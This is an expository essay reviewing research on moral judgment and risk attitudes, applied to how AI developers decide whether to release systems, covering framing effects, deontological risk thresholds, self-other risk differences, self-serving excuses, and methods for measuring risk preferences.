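People also tend to pay more to eliminate a risk than to reduce it by the same amount. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study of a vaccine that cut the chance of disease from 20% to 10%. People found it more attractive when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains than when told that it worked in half of cases. A developer could describe a safeguard as halving the risk of misuse or as blocking one of two equally likely attacks. Colleagues would probably be more willing to release the system after hearing the second description.

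Counts can mislead people too. *Biases in medical decision-making* (Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues, 2026) asked 748 people in the UK how likely they would be to take various vaccines and treatments, given how many people had received each one and how many had suffered side effects. People generally preferred the safer medicines. But when the rates of side effects were similar, a smaller count increased willingness to take vaccines more than willingness to take treatments. Much of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for attitudes to vaccination and anxiety about illness. The paper also cites a 1997 experiment in which people judged cancer riskier when it was described as killing 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it was described as killing 24.14 in 100, even though the second rate is nearly twice as high. A list of incidents involving an AI system could similarly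 mislead an evaluator if it leaves out how many people used the system.

### Putting some people at risk to help others

Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, studied choices about whether to endanger one group for the sake of another, which the disease problem does not involve. In their scenario, Bob can fire a rocket that will destroy a missile heading for a house, but the explosion may kill people standing in a field. Each of 616 participants read one version of it and rated whether Bob should fire.

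When the rocket would save five people and was certain to kill one, 86% of participants thought Bob should fire it. When it had a 1% chance of killing 100 people, 92% did. The chance of harm ranged from 1% to 100%, and it had no significant effect on support when the expected number of deaths stayed the same. The expected number of deaths did matter, with support falling from 88% when Bob saved five people for each expected death to 72% when he saved only 1.25. The sample was large enough to detect a big effect of probability, but it could have missed a small one. These results suggest that people roughly multiplied the harm by its chance, and did not show the preference for gambles that they show in the disease problem.

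In the 1% version, the rocket either kills all 100 people or kills nobody. Exposing 100 people to separate 1% risks would also kill one person on average, but would have a 63% chance of killing at least one. The rocket experiment only covers the first kind of risk, but AI systems can create both. A hidden flaw in a model that many hospitals use could cause deaths at all of them at once, while occasional bad advice would harm patients separately.

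Making the benefit uncertain had a much larger effect. In the next experiment, with 603 participants, the rocket was certain to kill people in the field, but the missile's chance of hitting the house varied. The researchers again held the average numbers of deaths and rescues constant. Support fell from 84% when the missile was sure to hit to 40% when it had a 1% chance of hitting. Participants generally approved of killing four people to save five for certain, but not of killing four to remove a 1% chance that 500 would die.

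This is a problem for a developer whose system might prevent a disaster that will probably never happen. People may not think the system's expected benefits justify a definite harm, even if those benefits are large. It is less clear what people would think of a system that might fail to work, because Bob's rocket always destroyed the missile and the only uncertainty was whether the people in the house needed saving.

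An earlier set of experiments complicates the finding that people multiply harm by its chance. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), participants rated from −5 to 5 how confident they were that a character named Harry should save two people by increasing the risk that a group of four bystanders would die. The increase was always 25 percentage points, or one expected death, but the starting risk varied.

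| Change in the risk to four bystanders | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0% to 25% | 1.55 |
| 25% to 50% | 1.19 |
| 50% to 75% | 0.89 |
| 75% to 100% | −0.55 |

People cared more about the final level of risk than about how much Harry increased it. In a second experiment, with 329 participants, the average rating was 1.27 for plans that ended at a 50% risk and −1.18 for plans that ended at 100%. Whether the risk rose by 25 or 50 percentage points made no significant difference. The results were similar among the 235 participants who correctly recalled both the starting and final risks, so inattention doesn't explain them.

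Participants strayed even further from minimising expected deaths when they compared plans side by side. They preferred raising one group's risk from 0% to 85%, which adds 3.4 expected deaths, to raising another group's from 85% to 100%, which adds 0.6. They had no significant preference between raising the risk from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, although the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second 0.2. When each participant had rated only one of these last two plans, those who rated the first clearly opposed it and those who rated the second clearly supported it. Ryazanov and colleagues treat the side-by-side answers as people's considered judgments, but admit that these answers are no easier to defend.

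For most AI systems this hardly matters, because users start close to zero risk, so the increase in risk nearly equals the final level. It matters when people are already in danger, as very sick patients are. A developer might argue that her release adds only five percentage points to a 95% risk of death. These experiments suggest that people would find this argument less persuasive than the small increase implies, because her release would make the deaths certain.

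The results of the two sets of experiments seem to conflict. If people always cared mainly about the final risk, participants in the rocket experiment should have preferred a 1% chance of killing 100 people to killing one person for certain, but they didn't. One possible reason is that the number of potential victims rose as the probability fell, and the larger number may have cancelled out the appeal of the lower probability. Another is that Harry's bystanders often faced some risk before he acted, while Bob's did not. Testing these explanations would require an experiment that separately varied the probability of harm, the number of potential victims and the risk they already faced.

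Results also differ when money is at stake instead of lives. In the last of the 2021 experiments, participants judged plans that raised the risk to ten people in order to save five. The average rating was 0.71 for an increase from 5% to 50%, and −0.56 for an increase from 50% to 95%. When the same plans involved investments of $10,000 and $5,000, the ratings barely differed (0.12 and 0.05). A developer's responses to probabilities in bets for money may therefore not predict their responses to probabilities of death.

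### Do people believe the stated probabilities?

In *Ethics Under Uncertainty* (Kortenkamp and Moore, 2014), 140 students judged killing one person to save many as less appropriate and less moral when the consequences were uncertain. A follow-up experiment found that neither lower expected benefits nor a wish to avoid the worst case fully explained this. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a similar drop in support when researchers replaced "will" with "might". People may be discounting the benefits, relying more on rules, or worrying more about losses. The missile experiment suggests that discounting partly explains the drop, because support fell when only the benefit was uncertain.

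Participants may also disbelieve what they are told. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which 968 people took part. Participants replaced explicitly stated outcomes with their own estimates, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments. For example, someone who refuses to push a man in front of a trolley may doubt that his body would stop it.

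Even the way certainty is worded can change people's answers. Shou, Olney and colleagues found that people were less willing to kill one person to save others when the text said what "will" happen than when it gave the probability as 100% (*Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, 2020).

The problem is likely to be worse in a survey of AI professionals, because many of them have firm views about how dangerous these systems are. An evaluator who reads that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster may privately assume 10%, or one in a million, and answer accordingly. The researcher would then mistake a difference in belief for a difference in risk attitude. Researchers could catch at least some of these cases by asking respondents afterwards how likely they thought the disaster was.

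### Judging a risk after the harm has happened

People who judge a release after an accident know the outcome, which the developer could not have known when deciding. Nadine Fleischhut, Björn Meder and Gerd Gigerenzer tested how this knowledge affects moral judgment in their 2017 paper *Moral Hindsight*. Compared with participants who didn't yet know the outcome, those who knew that an action had caused harmful side effects judged it less permissible, and those who knew that no harm had followed judged it more permissible. Knowing the outcome also changed estimates of how likely the harm had been. The estimates changed however participants said they had reached their judgments, but the moral judgments changed only among those who said they had mainly weighed costs against benefits.

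Some of this may be reasonable. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that the scenarios did not give a probability, so the outcome was evidence about how risky the action had been. Suppose half of all releases of some kind have a 1% chance of causing harm and the other half have a 10% chance. Before a release, the best estimate of its risk is 5.5%. If harm follows, the release was probably one of the riskier ones, and the best estimate of its original risk rises to about 9.2%. But if everyone already knew the chance was 1%, the harm shouldn't change anyone's view of the decision.

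The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses an example by Frank Jackson that shows why outcomes are a poor guide to whether a decision was right. Jill, a doctor, is treating a patient for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. The natural answer is that she should prescribe A, although she knows another drug would be better. A critic who later learns that B was the cure could say she chose the wrong drug, but would be right only in a sense that couldn't have helped her decide. A developer who releases a restricted version of her system is often in Jill's position, because she can't know beforehand whether the full release would go perfectly.

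Two developers can take the same 1% risk and end up with very different reputations, depending on whether harm occurs. This effect will influence the answers when researchers ask people to evaluate past releases. Researchers could reduce it by describing the evidence available at the time and withholding the outcome, but that won't work for a famous accident.

### Known victims and statistical ones

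After an accident, people can also learn who the victims are. Psychologists have long suspected that people care more about an identified victim than about a statistical one, meaning an unknown member of a group. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the classic experiment in 2007. Participants could donate up to $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about hunger in Africa.

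The identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous victims, has not held up well. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated an earlier experiment with about 1,000 people and reported in 2023 that they found no support for the effect. An earlier meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had found an average correlation of only 0.05. Small differences may exist in some settings, but it would be rash to assume that executives accept risks to the public mainly because the victims are anonymous.

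These studies also measured donations, which are a long way from decisions to put people in danger. The 2021 dilemmas are a slightly closer test. Some versions set one bystander against a group of eight, so participants might have felt extra sympathy for that bystander. Ryazanov and colleagues reran several of these with two bystanders and a group of sixteen. Participants again responded the same way whether an action cut the group's risk from, say, 100% to 75% or from 25% to 0%, so sympathy for a single victim could not have been masking a preference for one reduction over the other.

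### Turning a rule against harm into a rule about risk

People who believe it is always wrong to kill an innocent person have to decide how that rule applies to actions that only might kill someone. If the rule forbids any chance of killing, nobody may drive a car or release medical software. If it forbids only actions that are certain to kill, it almost never applies, because hardly anything is certain. A usable rule has to fall somewhere between these extremes.

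One option is a rule that forbids an act if and only if the chance that it kills an innocent person is above some fixed level. This resembles a risk threshold for AI, a limit that a company or regulator sets in advance on the probability and severity of harm.

Jackson and Smith (2006) raised a problem for limits of this kind in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may be innocent and unaware of the danger. Suppose the rule allows up to a 5% chance of killing an innocent person. If there is a 4% chance that the skier is innocent, the rule permits shooting him. Now suppose that a second skier threatens another ten people and has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits shooting him too. But the chance that at least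 one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both even though it permits shooting each one.

A company that releases many systems faces the same problem. Say its limit is a 1% chance of causing a death, and it makes 20 releases that each carry an independent chance of 0.9%. Every release is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of them kills somebody is

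1 − 0.991²⁰ ≈ 16.5%

The company could also get around the limit by splitting up a forbidden release. A launch with a 1.8% chance of causing a death breaks the limit, but two regional launches with independent chances of about 0.9% each do not. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) calls this problem partition sensitivity, meaning that the verdict depends on how we divide up the acts.

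The 16.5% figure assumes that the releases are independent. If all 20 systems share one hidden flaw, they may all be dangerous or all be safe, and the chance of at least one death could be as low as 0.9%. An accident would then be less likely but would cause more deaths. A limit on the probability of "a death" does not account for how many people would die.

People don't reliably notice how separate choices add up. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions together. In the first, 84% took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000. In the second, 87% took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Most students (73%) made both choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the student wins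 or loses. When the researchers showed the combined options to another 86 people, all chose the better one. A committee that approves releases one at a time could make a similar mistake.

Applying the limit to the whole series, the obvious fix, would make a release's approval depend on how many came before it. A company that allowed itself a total risk of 1% a year could make ten releases with a 0.1% chance of harm each, but it would have to cancel an equally risky eleventh because that would take the total to about 1.1%. This fix also leaves open whose releases count. If 50 companies each take the full 1% risk and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a death is about 39%.

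Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the limit by denying that the risks should be added together. On their view, constraints against harming protect individual people, and a group is not a further person with rights of its own. Each skier has a claim against being shot if he is innocent, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. Nobody faces a 7.84% chance of being wrongly killed, so you may shoot both.

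For AI releases, this suggests a limit on the risk to each person. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and each release exposes each of a million users to a 0.9 in 100,000 chance. If every release reaches different users, the company can continue indefinitely. If the same people use two of the systems, their total risk rises to about 1.8 in 100,000, and the company has to stop. This seems a sensible way to decide which risks to add up, but a rule that began as a prohibition on killing would allow a release that kills nine people on average and, if the risks are independent, almost certainly kills someone.

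The other main option is to discount the prohibition by the probability of breaking it. Suppose a developer gives each death she causes a weight of w, compared with 1 for each death she prevents, as in the earlier example. If a release has a probability p of causing N deaths and will certainly save B people, she may release it when

w × p × N < B

With w = 5, N = 100 and B = 20, she may release the system if the chance of disaster is below 4%. A second release with the same figures and different beneficiaries doubles both sides of the inequality, so if each release is permitted separately, both are permitted together. The rule therefore avoids Jackson and Smith's problem. It also fits the rocket experiment, in which people judged a small chance of many deaths much as they judged a certain death.

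Discounting doesn't help someone who thinks the prohibition is absolute. She would have to give w an infinite value, and then even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone would outweigh any benefit. Discounting suits people who accept threshold deontology, the view that killing is normally wrong but becomes permissible when enough is at stake. Even they may not like that, with the same weight, the developer could accept a 50% chance of killing 100 people if the system was certain to save more than 250.

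A developer could also combine the two approaches by capping the risk to each individual and then requiring the expected benefits to outweigh the discounted harm. The release to a million users would pass the cap, but with nine expected deaths and a weight of 5, she could go ahead only if it would save more than 45 people.

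## Do people take different risks when others bear the harm?

A researcher could measure a developer's attitude to risk by asking her to gamble with her own money. This is cheap, and economists understand it well. But her answers would show how she weighs her own possible losses, and a release mostly puts other people at risk. How much risk she accepts for them may also depend on how much she cares about their losses, whether she will have to answer for the outcome, and what she stands to gain. (Whether her own taste for risk should count at all when strangers bear the harm is a separate, moral question.)

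### Choosing on someone else's behalf

The simplest experiments compare the risks people take for themselves with the risks they take for somebody else. *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020) found that people made slightly riskier choices for others, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) combined 49 studies, with 7,576 participants in total, and found no overall difference (0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.11).

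The average conceals effects in opposite directions. In this table, a positive number means that people took more risk for others than for themselves.

| Type of decision | Number of effects | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Personal relationships | 9 | +0.55 |
| Medical | 15 | −0.27 |
| Money, all studies | 54 | +0.01 |
| Money, gains only | 24 | +0.16 (borderline) |
| Money, losses only | 12 | −0.26 |
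| Money, a gain with a possible loss | 18 | −0.02 |

If people would otherwise split evenly, the medical figure means that about 56% would take a risk when choosing for themselves and 44% would when choosing for someone else. For relationship choices, such as whether to ask somebody out, the shares are about 38% and 62%.

One explanation, called social values theory, is that people choose for others whatever their society approves of. Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) tested this in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, using scenarios about physical safety, where most people value caution. Participants were more cautious for a friend than for themselves. If the theory is right, a developer's decision may depend on whether her colleagues admire bold launches or careful ones.

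People can also be cautious on behalf of others to protect themselves. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear legal consequences. They also cite an investment experiment in which people took more risk with others' money than with their own, but the difference disappeared when participants were accountable for their choices.

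It is unclear which row of the table applies to an AI release. A release usually offers a gain with a possible loss, and for such choices the money studies found no difference between choosing for oneself and for others. But the loss may be an injury, and people were more cautious for others in medical decisions. The medical choices were hypothetical. Nearly all the money studies used sums below $1,000, and those that paid out often paid less than $10. Only five of the effects came from decisions for a group, and none of those were medical. Batteux and colleagues conclude that people are more cautious with the health of friends and relatives than with that of strangers. Their estimates don't support this well, because the difference was slightly larger for strangers (−0.32 against −0.26), though the estimate for strangers came from only four effects.

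Even where the average difference is zero, a person's own gambles may poorly predict those she would take for others. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making* (2017), risk-averse participants took more risk for a stranger than for themselves, and risk-seeking participants took less. Both groups took about as much risk for a friend as for themselves. In *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2017), choices for a stranger were also less extreme, as participants were less cautious about the stranger's gains and gambled less to avoid the stranger's losses. Noise could explain some of the first result, because a person who looks unusually cautious in one set of choices will tend to look more average in the next. But if the pattern is real, two developers who differ greatly in their private gambles might make similar decisions about risks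 to the public.

How people learn about a risk may also affect whether they are more cautious on behalf of others. In *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) found that participants chose more cautiously for others than for themselves when they had learned the odds from experience, but not when they had read a description of them. An evaluator who has watched a model fail might therefore be more protective of users than an executive who reads the failure rate in a report.

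Most of this research used students and other laypeople. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, ran four pre-registered experiments in Norway with 1,337 people, including financial advisers, municipal leaders and hospital leaders. They chose between a safe and a risky plan for a pension, job cuts or a salary negotiation, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. In high-stakes hypothetical scenarios like these, Polman and Wu had found that people were much more cautious for others, by 0.66 to 0.78 standard deviations. Mayiwar's samples were large enough to probably detect differences of that size. But on a nine-point scale of preference for the risky plan, the gap between self and other was 0.26 points among the financial advisers and at most 0.05 in the other experiments. None of these gaps was significant,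 although the advisers picked the risky plan less often for clients when Mayiwar counted which plan they chose instead of using the scale. In all four experiments, people were more willing to gamble when the outcomes were described as losses. These professionals are closer to AI executives than students are, but none of them faced the decision that engineers and drug regulators face about whether to expose the public to injury.

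### Money against electric shocks

In those experiments the decision maker usually gained nothing from the other person's risk. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, studied people who could profit from someone else's pain. They randomly assigned one participant to be the decider and another to be the receiver, who remained anonymous. The decider repeatedly chose between a larger and a smaller number of painful electric shocks, each paired with a different sum of money. The decider always gained or lost the money, but the shocks were for the decider in some trials and for the receiver in others. The researchers separately varied whether the decider paid to prevent shocks or earned money by adding them.

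Most deciders put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own. Medical Xpress (2014) reported the average prices for 20 shocks.

| Choice | Shocks to self | Shocks to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to prevent 20 shocks | £4 | £8 |
| Payment needed to add 20 shocks | £6 | £10 |

*Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, a later article about this research, explains that a model with separate measures of harm aversion for self and others described the choices best. In a simple version, the value of accepting more shocks for more money is

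(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ (kappa) runs from 0, for someone who cares only about money, to 1, for someone who would give up any sum to prevent a single shock. The decider is indifferent when the price of a shock is κ/(1 − κ). With money in pounds, the payments needed to add shocks imply a κ of about 0.23 for the decider's own pain and 0.33 for the stranger's.

Both numbers measure how bad a harm is when it is sure to happen, so in the toy release they would affect the value of −500 and not the attitude to risk.

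This concern for others is also narrower than it looks. The same volunteers gave only about 20% of their winnings to charity when given the chance. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, repeated the comparison with 63 people and again found that participants were less willing to profit from a stranger's shocks than from their own. But they were least willing to take shocks so that a stranger could earn money, and across the whole experiment they ended up with more money and fewer shocks than the strangers.

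Volz and colleagues also varied who received the money when a stranger took the shocks. Participants accepted about as many offers when they received the money as when the stranger did, although the difference was close to significance (p = 0.06). There was therefore no clear sign that personal profit made them more willing to hurt someone. Personal benefit did affect judgments in *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014), which used hypothetical dilemmas about killing one person to save others. In those dilemmas, however, the benefit could be the decision maker's own survival.

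Surveys may overstate people's reluctance to profit from harm. *What we say and what we do* (2012) compared real and hypothetical versions of a choice similar to the shock task, and found that people were more willing to hurt someone for money when the money and the pain were real. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version of the shock task with imaginary shocks and money. Participants still gave up money more often to spare a stranger than to spare themselves, in 46% of trials compared with 37%.

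### Risk as an excuse

In these experiments, a shock was certain if the decider chose it and the researchers picked that trial to carry out. People have more room to favour themselves when outcomes are uncertain. For instance, donors give less when their money might achieve nothing, which could be because they genuinely dislike risk or because they want an excuse to keep the money.

Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, separated these explanations in an experiment with 100 Stanford undergraduates. She first found the donation to the American Red Cross, $X, that each student considered as good as receiving $10. This donation averaged $17.30. The students then valued lotteries that paid either $10 to them or $X to the charity, with probabilities from 5% to 95%, and otherwise paid nothing. Since each student found the two prizes equally good, the same chance of getting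 nothing should have reduced the value of both by the same proportion.

As the main control, students valued each lottery in two ways. In one set of choices, the lottery and the sure payment went to the same recipient, so a student choosing between two payments to the charity could not keep any money and had no use for an excuse. In those choices, a 5% chance that the charity would get nothing reduced the lottery's value by 8%. In the other set, students chose between the charity's lottery and a sure payment to themselves, and the same 5% chance reduced the lottery's value by 32%. On average, a student who would give up $10 for a certain donation would give up only about $6.80 for one with a 95% chance of arriving, compared with the roughly $9.20 implied by her choices between payments to the charity.

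Students treated risks to their own payments in the opposite way. When there was no trade-off with the charity, a 50% chance of getting nothing cut the value of both kinds of lottery by about half. When there was a trade-off, it cut the value of the charity's lottery by 60% but the student's own by only 40%. Distrust of the Red Cross might explain why the charity's lottery lost more value with a trade-off, but it can't explain why the student's own lost less.

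Exley's main results cover only 57 of the students. Another 42 would not give up $10 for a $30 donation, so she couldn't find their X, and one gave inconsistent answers. Including the 42 makes the effect much larger, but the larger effect is hard to interpret because these students valued $30 for the charity at less than $10 for themselves even without any risk. Among the 57, about 65% leaned in the self-serving direction, some only slightly. Exley found a similar pattern in a smaller study where the money went to another participant instead of a charity, so the excuse isn't limited to charities.

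She also tested whether students would avoid learning the effects of their choices. Option A paid the student $6 and option B paid $5. The charity would get either $1 from A and $5 from B, or the reverse, and the student could find out which for free. One in five of the 100 students took A without looking, but took B when they knew that A would cost the charity $4. In the main group, students who behaved like this also relied more on risk to the charity as an excuse. A developer who skips a cheap safety test may similarly be avoiding a bad result that would make it hard to release the system, even if she would act responsibly on that result.

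### Ambiguity as an excuse

Developers have a motive to be too optimistic about what happens to other people. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, tested this kind of optimism. Participants chose between a fairly equal split of money and an unfair one that was less generous and made the other person's payment depend on a lottery. They chose the unfair split more often when the lottery's odds were ambiguous than when they knew the chance of winning was 50%.

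People usually dislike ambiguity in their own bets, as Ellsberg's urn shows, so this is the opposite of what we would expect. Haisley and Weber reported in an earlier version of the work, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness* (2005), that participants also overestimated the ambiguous lottery's average payment, even though they could earn money for accurate estimates. The effect disappeared when the researchers first had participants commit to the negative view of ambiguity they held before a favourable view could benefit them. This control should have made no difference if participants had simply liked ambiguous lotteries.

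In the toy release, the ambiguity-averse developer withholds because she judges deployment by its worst case. If she instead judges it by the most favourable case, a 0.2% chance of harm, deploying is worth 10 − 0.002 × 510, or about +9, so she releases. A test with her own money might correctly show that she dislikes ambiguity but still lead a researcher to mispredict her decision about a product that would make her rich.

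### When the developer gains from the release

A developer can care a great deal about strangers and still make this kind of excuse. Suppose she is risk-neutral but counts the bad outcome as −1,000, and narrowly decides to withhold at a 1% chance of harm. If the prospect of profit leads her to put the chance at 0.5%, deploying is worth 9.95 − 5 = +4.95, and she releases. She would look optimistic, and asking her for the probability would not expose the problem, because she may sincerely believe the lower figure. It would be better to get her estimate before she knows what she stands to gain, or to compare it with her estimate for a similar product that earns her nothing.

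None of these experiments shows how large the bias would be at an AI company. In Exley's and Haisley and Weber's experiments, the other party could at worst miss out on a small payment. People may be less willing to make excuses when the possible outcome is an injury, and the shock experiments give some reason to expect this. A developer also has far more to gain than a student with $10 at stake, which would probably strengthen the temptation to be optimistic. But she may also face lawsuits, public blame or even the harm itself if the release goes badly, which would probably weaken it. Experiments with students and small sums can't show which effect is larger.

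## How are risk attitudes measured, and do the measures agree?

Most experiments on harm to others compare the average choices of groups. To learn whether a particular developer is cautious or bold, a researcher needs a measure that works for individuals. Elicitation is any procedure that draws out a person's beliefs or preferences through questions, choices or ratings. Economists usually offer people gambles and infer their attitudes from their choices, while psychologists more often ask people to describe themselves.

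### A list of ten choices

In a multiple price list, participants make a series of choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the terms change a little each time. The best-known version comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). The safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. In each of the ten choices, both options have the same chance of the higher payment. After the participant has made all ten, the experimenter picks one at random and plays it for money.

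| Chance of the higher payment | Average, safe option | Average, risky option | Choose safe if γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | −1.71 |
| 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | −0.95 |
| 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | −0.49 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 |
| 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 |
| 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 |
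| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | never |

A risk-neutral person picks the option with the higher average payoff, so she makes four safe choices and then switches to the risky option. The last row is a check that people understand the task, since it offers a choice between a sure $2.00 and a sure $3.85.

Someone who switches later gives up money on average to avoid ending up with 10 cents. The last column converts her switching point into the curvature parameter γ. Suppose γ is 0.5, which makes utility proportional to the square root of the payment. In the sixth row, the two options are worth

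safe: 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 ≈ 1.354

risky: 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 ≈ 1.304

so she plays safe. In the seventh row, the values are about 1.369 and 1.468, so she switches, having made six safe choices. With a γ below 0.41 she would already have switched in the sixth row, and with a γ above 0.68 she would still play safe in the seventh. Six safe choices therefore imply a γ between 0.41 and 0.68, and four imply a γ between −0.15 and 0.15. Holt and Laury labelled people who made nine or ten safe choices "stay in bed".

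These ranges depend on strong assumptions, including that a few dollars are all the money the person has. If she also counted $10,000 of savings, six safe choices would require a γ of about 3,000 or more, which would make her absurdly cautious about larger gambles.

The calculation also assumes that caution comes from a curved utility function. The developer from the toy release has a straight utility function but squares the probability, p, of doing better. She prefers the risky option only when 3.35 × p² is greater than 1.5, so p must be above about 67%. She also makes six safe choices, so the list would assign her a γ of around 0.5. If the experimenter added $100 to every payment, a person who really had a γ of 0.5 would make only four safe choices, but this developer would still make six. *Measuring Risk Aversion Model-Independently* (Maier and Rüger, 2010) presents a price list that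 avoids part of this problem by ranking people by risk aversion without assuming a specific theory of utility.

The size of the stakes also affects people's answers. At the original stakes, about two thirds of participants made more than four safe choices. Holt and Laury then multiplied every payment by 20, so that the risky option paid $77 or $2. The share making more than four safe choices was 56% when the larger payments were imaginary and 81% when they were real. People were also more cautious with the large real payments than on low-stakes lists they completed before and after, so practice probably doesn't explain the difference. If each person had a single fixed γ, multiplying all the payments by the same number would not have changed their choices. Hypothetical questions about large stakes may therefore make people look bolder than they would be if the stakes were real.

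Even the list format can influence choices. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (*Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*) found that online workers chose a gamble over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list than when it stood alone. One possible reason is that only one row of the list determines the payment. A "sure" payment is then sure only if the experimenter picks its row, so it may lose some of the appeal that certainty usually has.

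### Pairs, menus and prices

Random lottery pairs are simpler for participants. Each question shows two gambles from a large set, and the participant picks one. The answers don't directly give a number for the participant's risk attitude, so the researcher has to fit a statistical model to them.

Another method asks for one choice from an ordered set of gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues give this example:

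- a 10% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing
- an even chance of $10 or $1
- a sure $4

The averages are $10, $5.50 and $4. With the same utility functions as before, the first option is best if γ is below about 0.23, the third if γ is above about 0.63, and the second in between. Choosing takes seconds, but one careless answer puts the person in the wrong group. People who are unsure may also pick the middle option because it looks like a compromise.

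Thomas Dohmen and colleagues used a similar question in a large German survey. Respondents imagined winning 100,000 euros and chose whether to put none of it, 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 or all of it into an asset that was equally likely to double or halve in value. A risk-neutral person invests everything. If people consider only the winnings, anyone with a γ of 0.5 or less also invests everything, including some people who would make six safe choices on the Holt and Laury list. Only someone with a γ above about 4.9 would invest nothing. The question can therefore separate very cautious people from moderately cautious ones, but it can't tell which of the moderately cautious are actually risk-neutral.

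Researchers can also ask for a certainty equivalent (the sure amount a person values as much as the gamble) and calculate γ from it. One question gives a precise figure, but the figure depends on how the researcher asks it. Holt and Laury describe an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which people asked high prices to sell a gamble, which made them look risk-seeking, but offered low prices to buy one, which made them look risk-averse.

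The researcher can instead fix the sure amount and ask what chance of winning would make the gamble equally good. In theory, both methods should reveal the same attitude, but *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) reports that people look more risk-averse about gains and more risk-seeking about losses when measured with certainty equivalents than with this method.

### Asking people to describe themselves

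Dohmen and colleagues also asked about 22,000 people how willing they were to take risks in general, from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). The answers were related to smoking, traffic offences, choice of occupation and choices in experiments with real payments. Answering requires no arithmetic, but comparing the answers relies on people knowing their own attitudes and using the scale in similar ways. The result is a rank, not a value of γ. Someone who answers 8 reports being more willing to take risks than someone who answers 4, but wouldn't necessarily accept twice the risk.

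Dohmen's team also asked about risk-taking in particular areas of life, such as driving, health and money. Answers for different areas correlated at about 0.5, where 0 means that two measures are unrelated and 1 means that they rank people identically. A single underlying tendency could account for about 60% of the variation in answers, so a cautious driver may still take risks when buying shares.

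Weber and colleagues based the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking scale (DOSPERT) on these differences. They began with 101 items, each describing a risky activity such as co-signing a friend's car loan, bungee jumping or cheating in an exam, and tested them on 560 students. The finished scale covers financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each activity and, in an optional second part, how risky it seems and how much benefit they would expect. There is also an engineering version.

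The second part is there because, as in the toy release, people can refuse because of what they believe about the danger or because of their attitude to risk. Weber and colleagues separate these reasons with the formula

Preference = a × expected benefit + b × perceived risk + c

where b is the person's attitude to risk as she perceives it. A negative b means that perceived risk puts her off, and a positive b means that it attracts her. Suppose that three people rate white-water rafting on five-point scales, and that a = 0.5 and c = 3 for all of them.

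| Person | Expected benefit | Perceived risk | b | Likelihood of going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 3 |
| Cara | 4 | 2 | −1 | 3 |

Ben and Cara give the same answer about going. If a guide convinced Ben that the river was as safe as Ana thinks it is, his rating would rise to 4. Cara already thinks the river is that safe, so the guide's evidence wouldn't change her rating. In practice, a researcher estimates b from ratings of many activities, because one activity can't show how a person's willingness changes with perceived risk.

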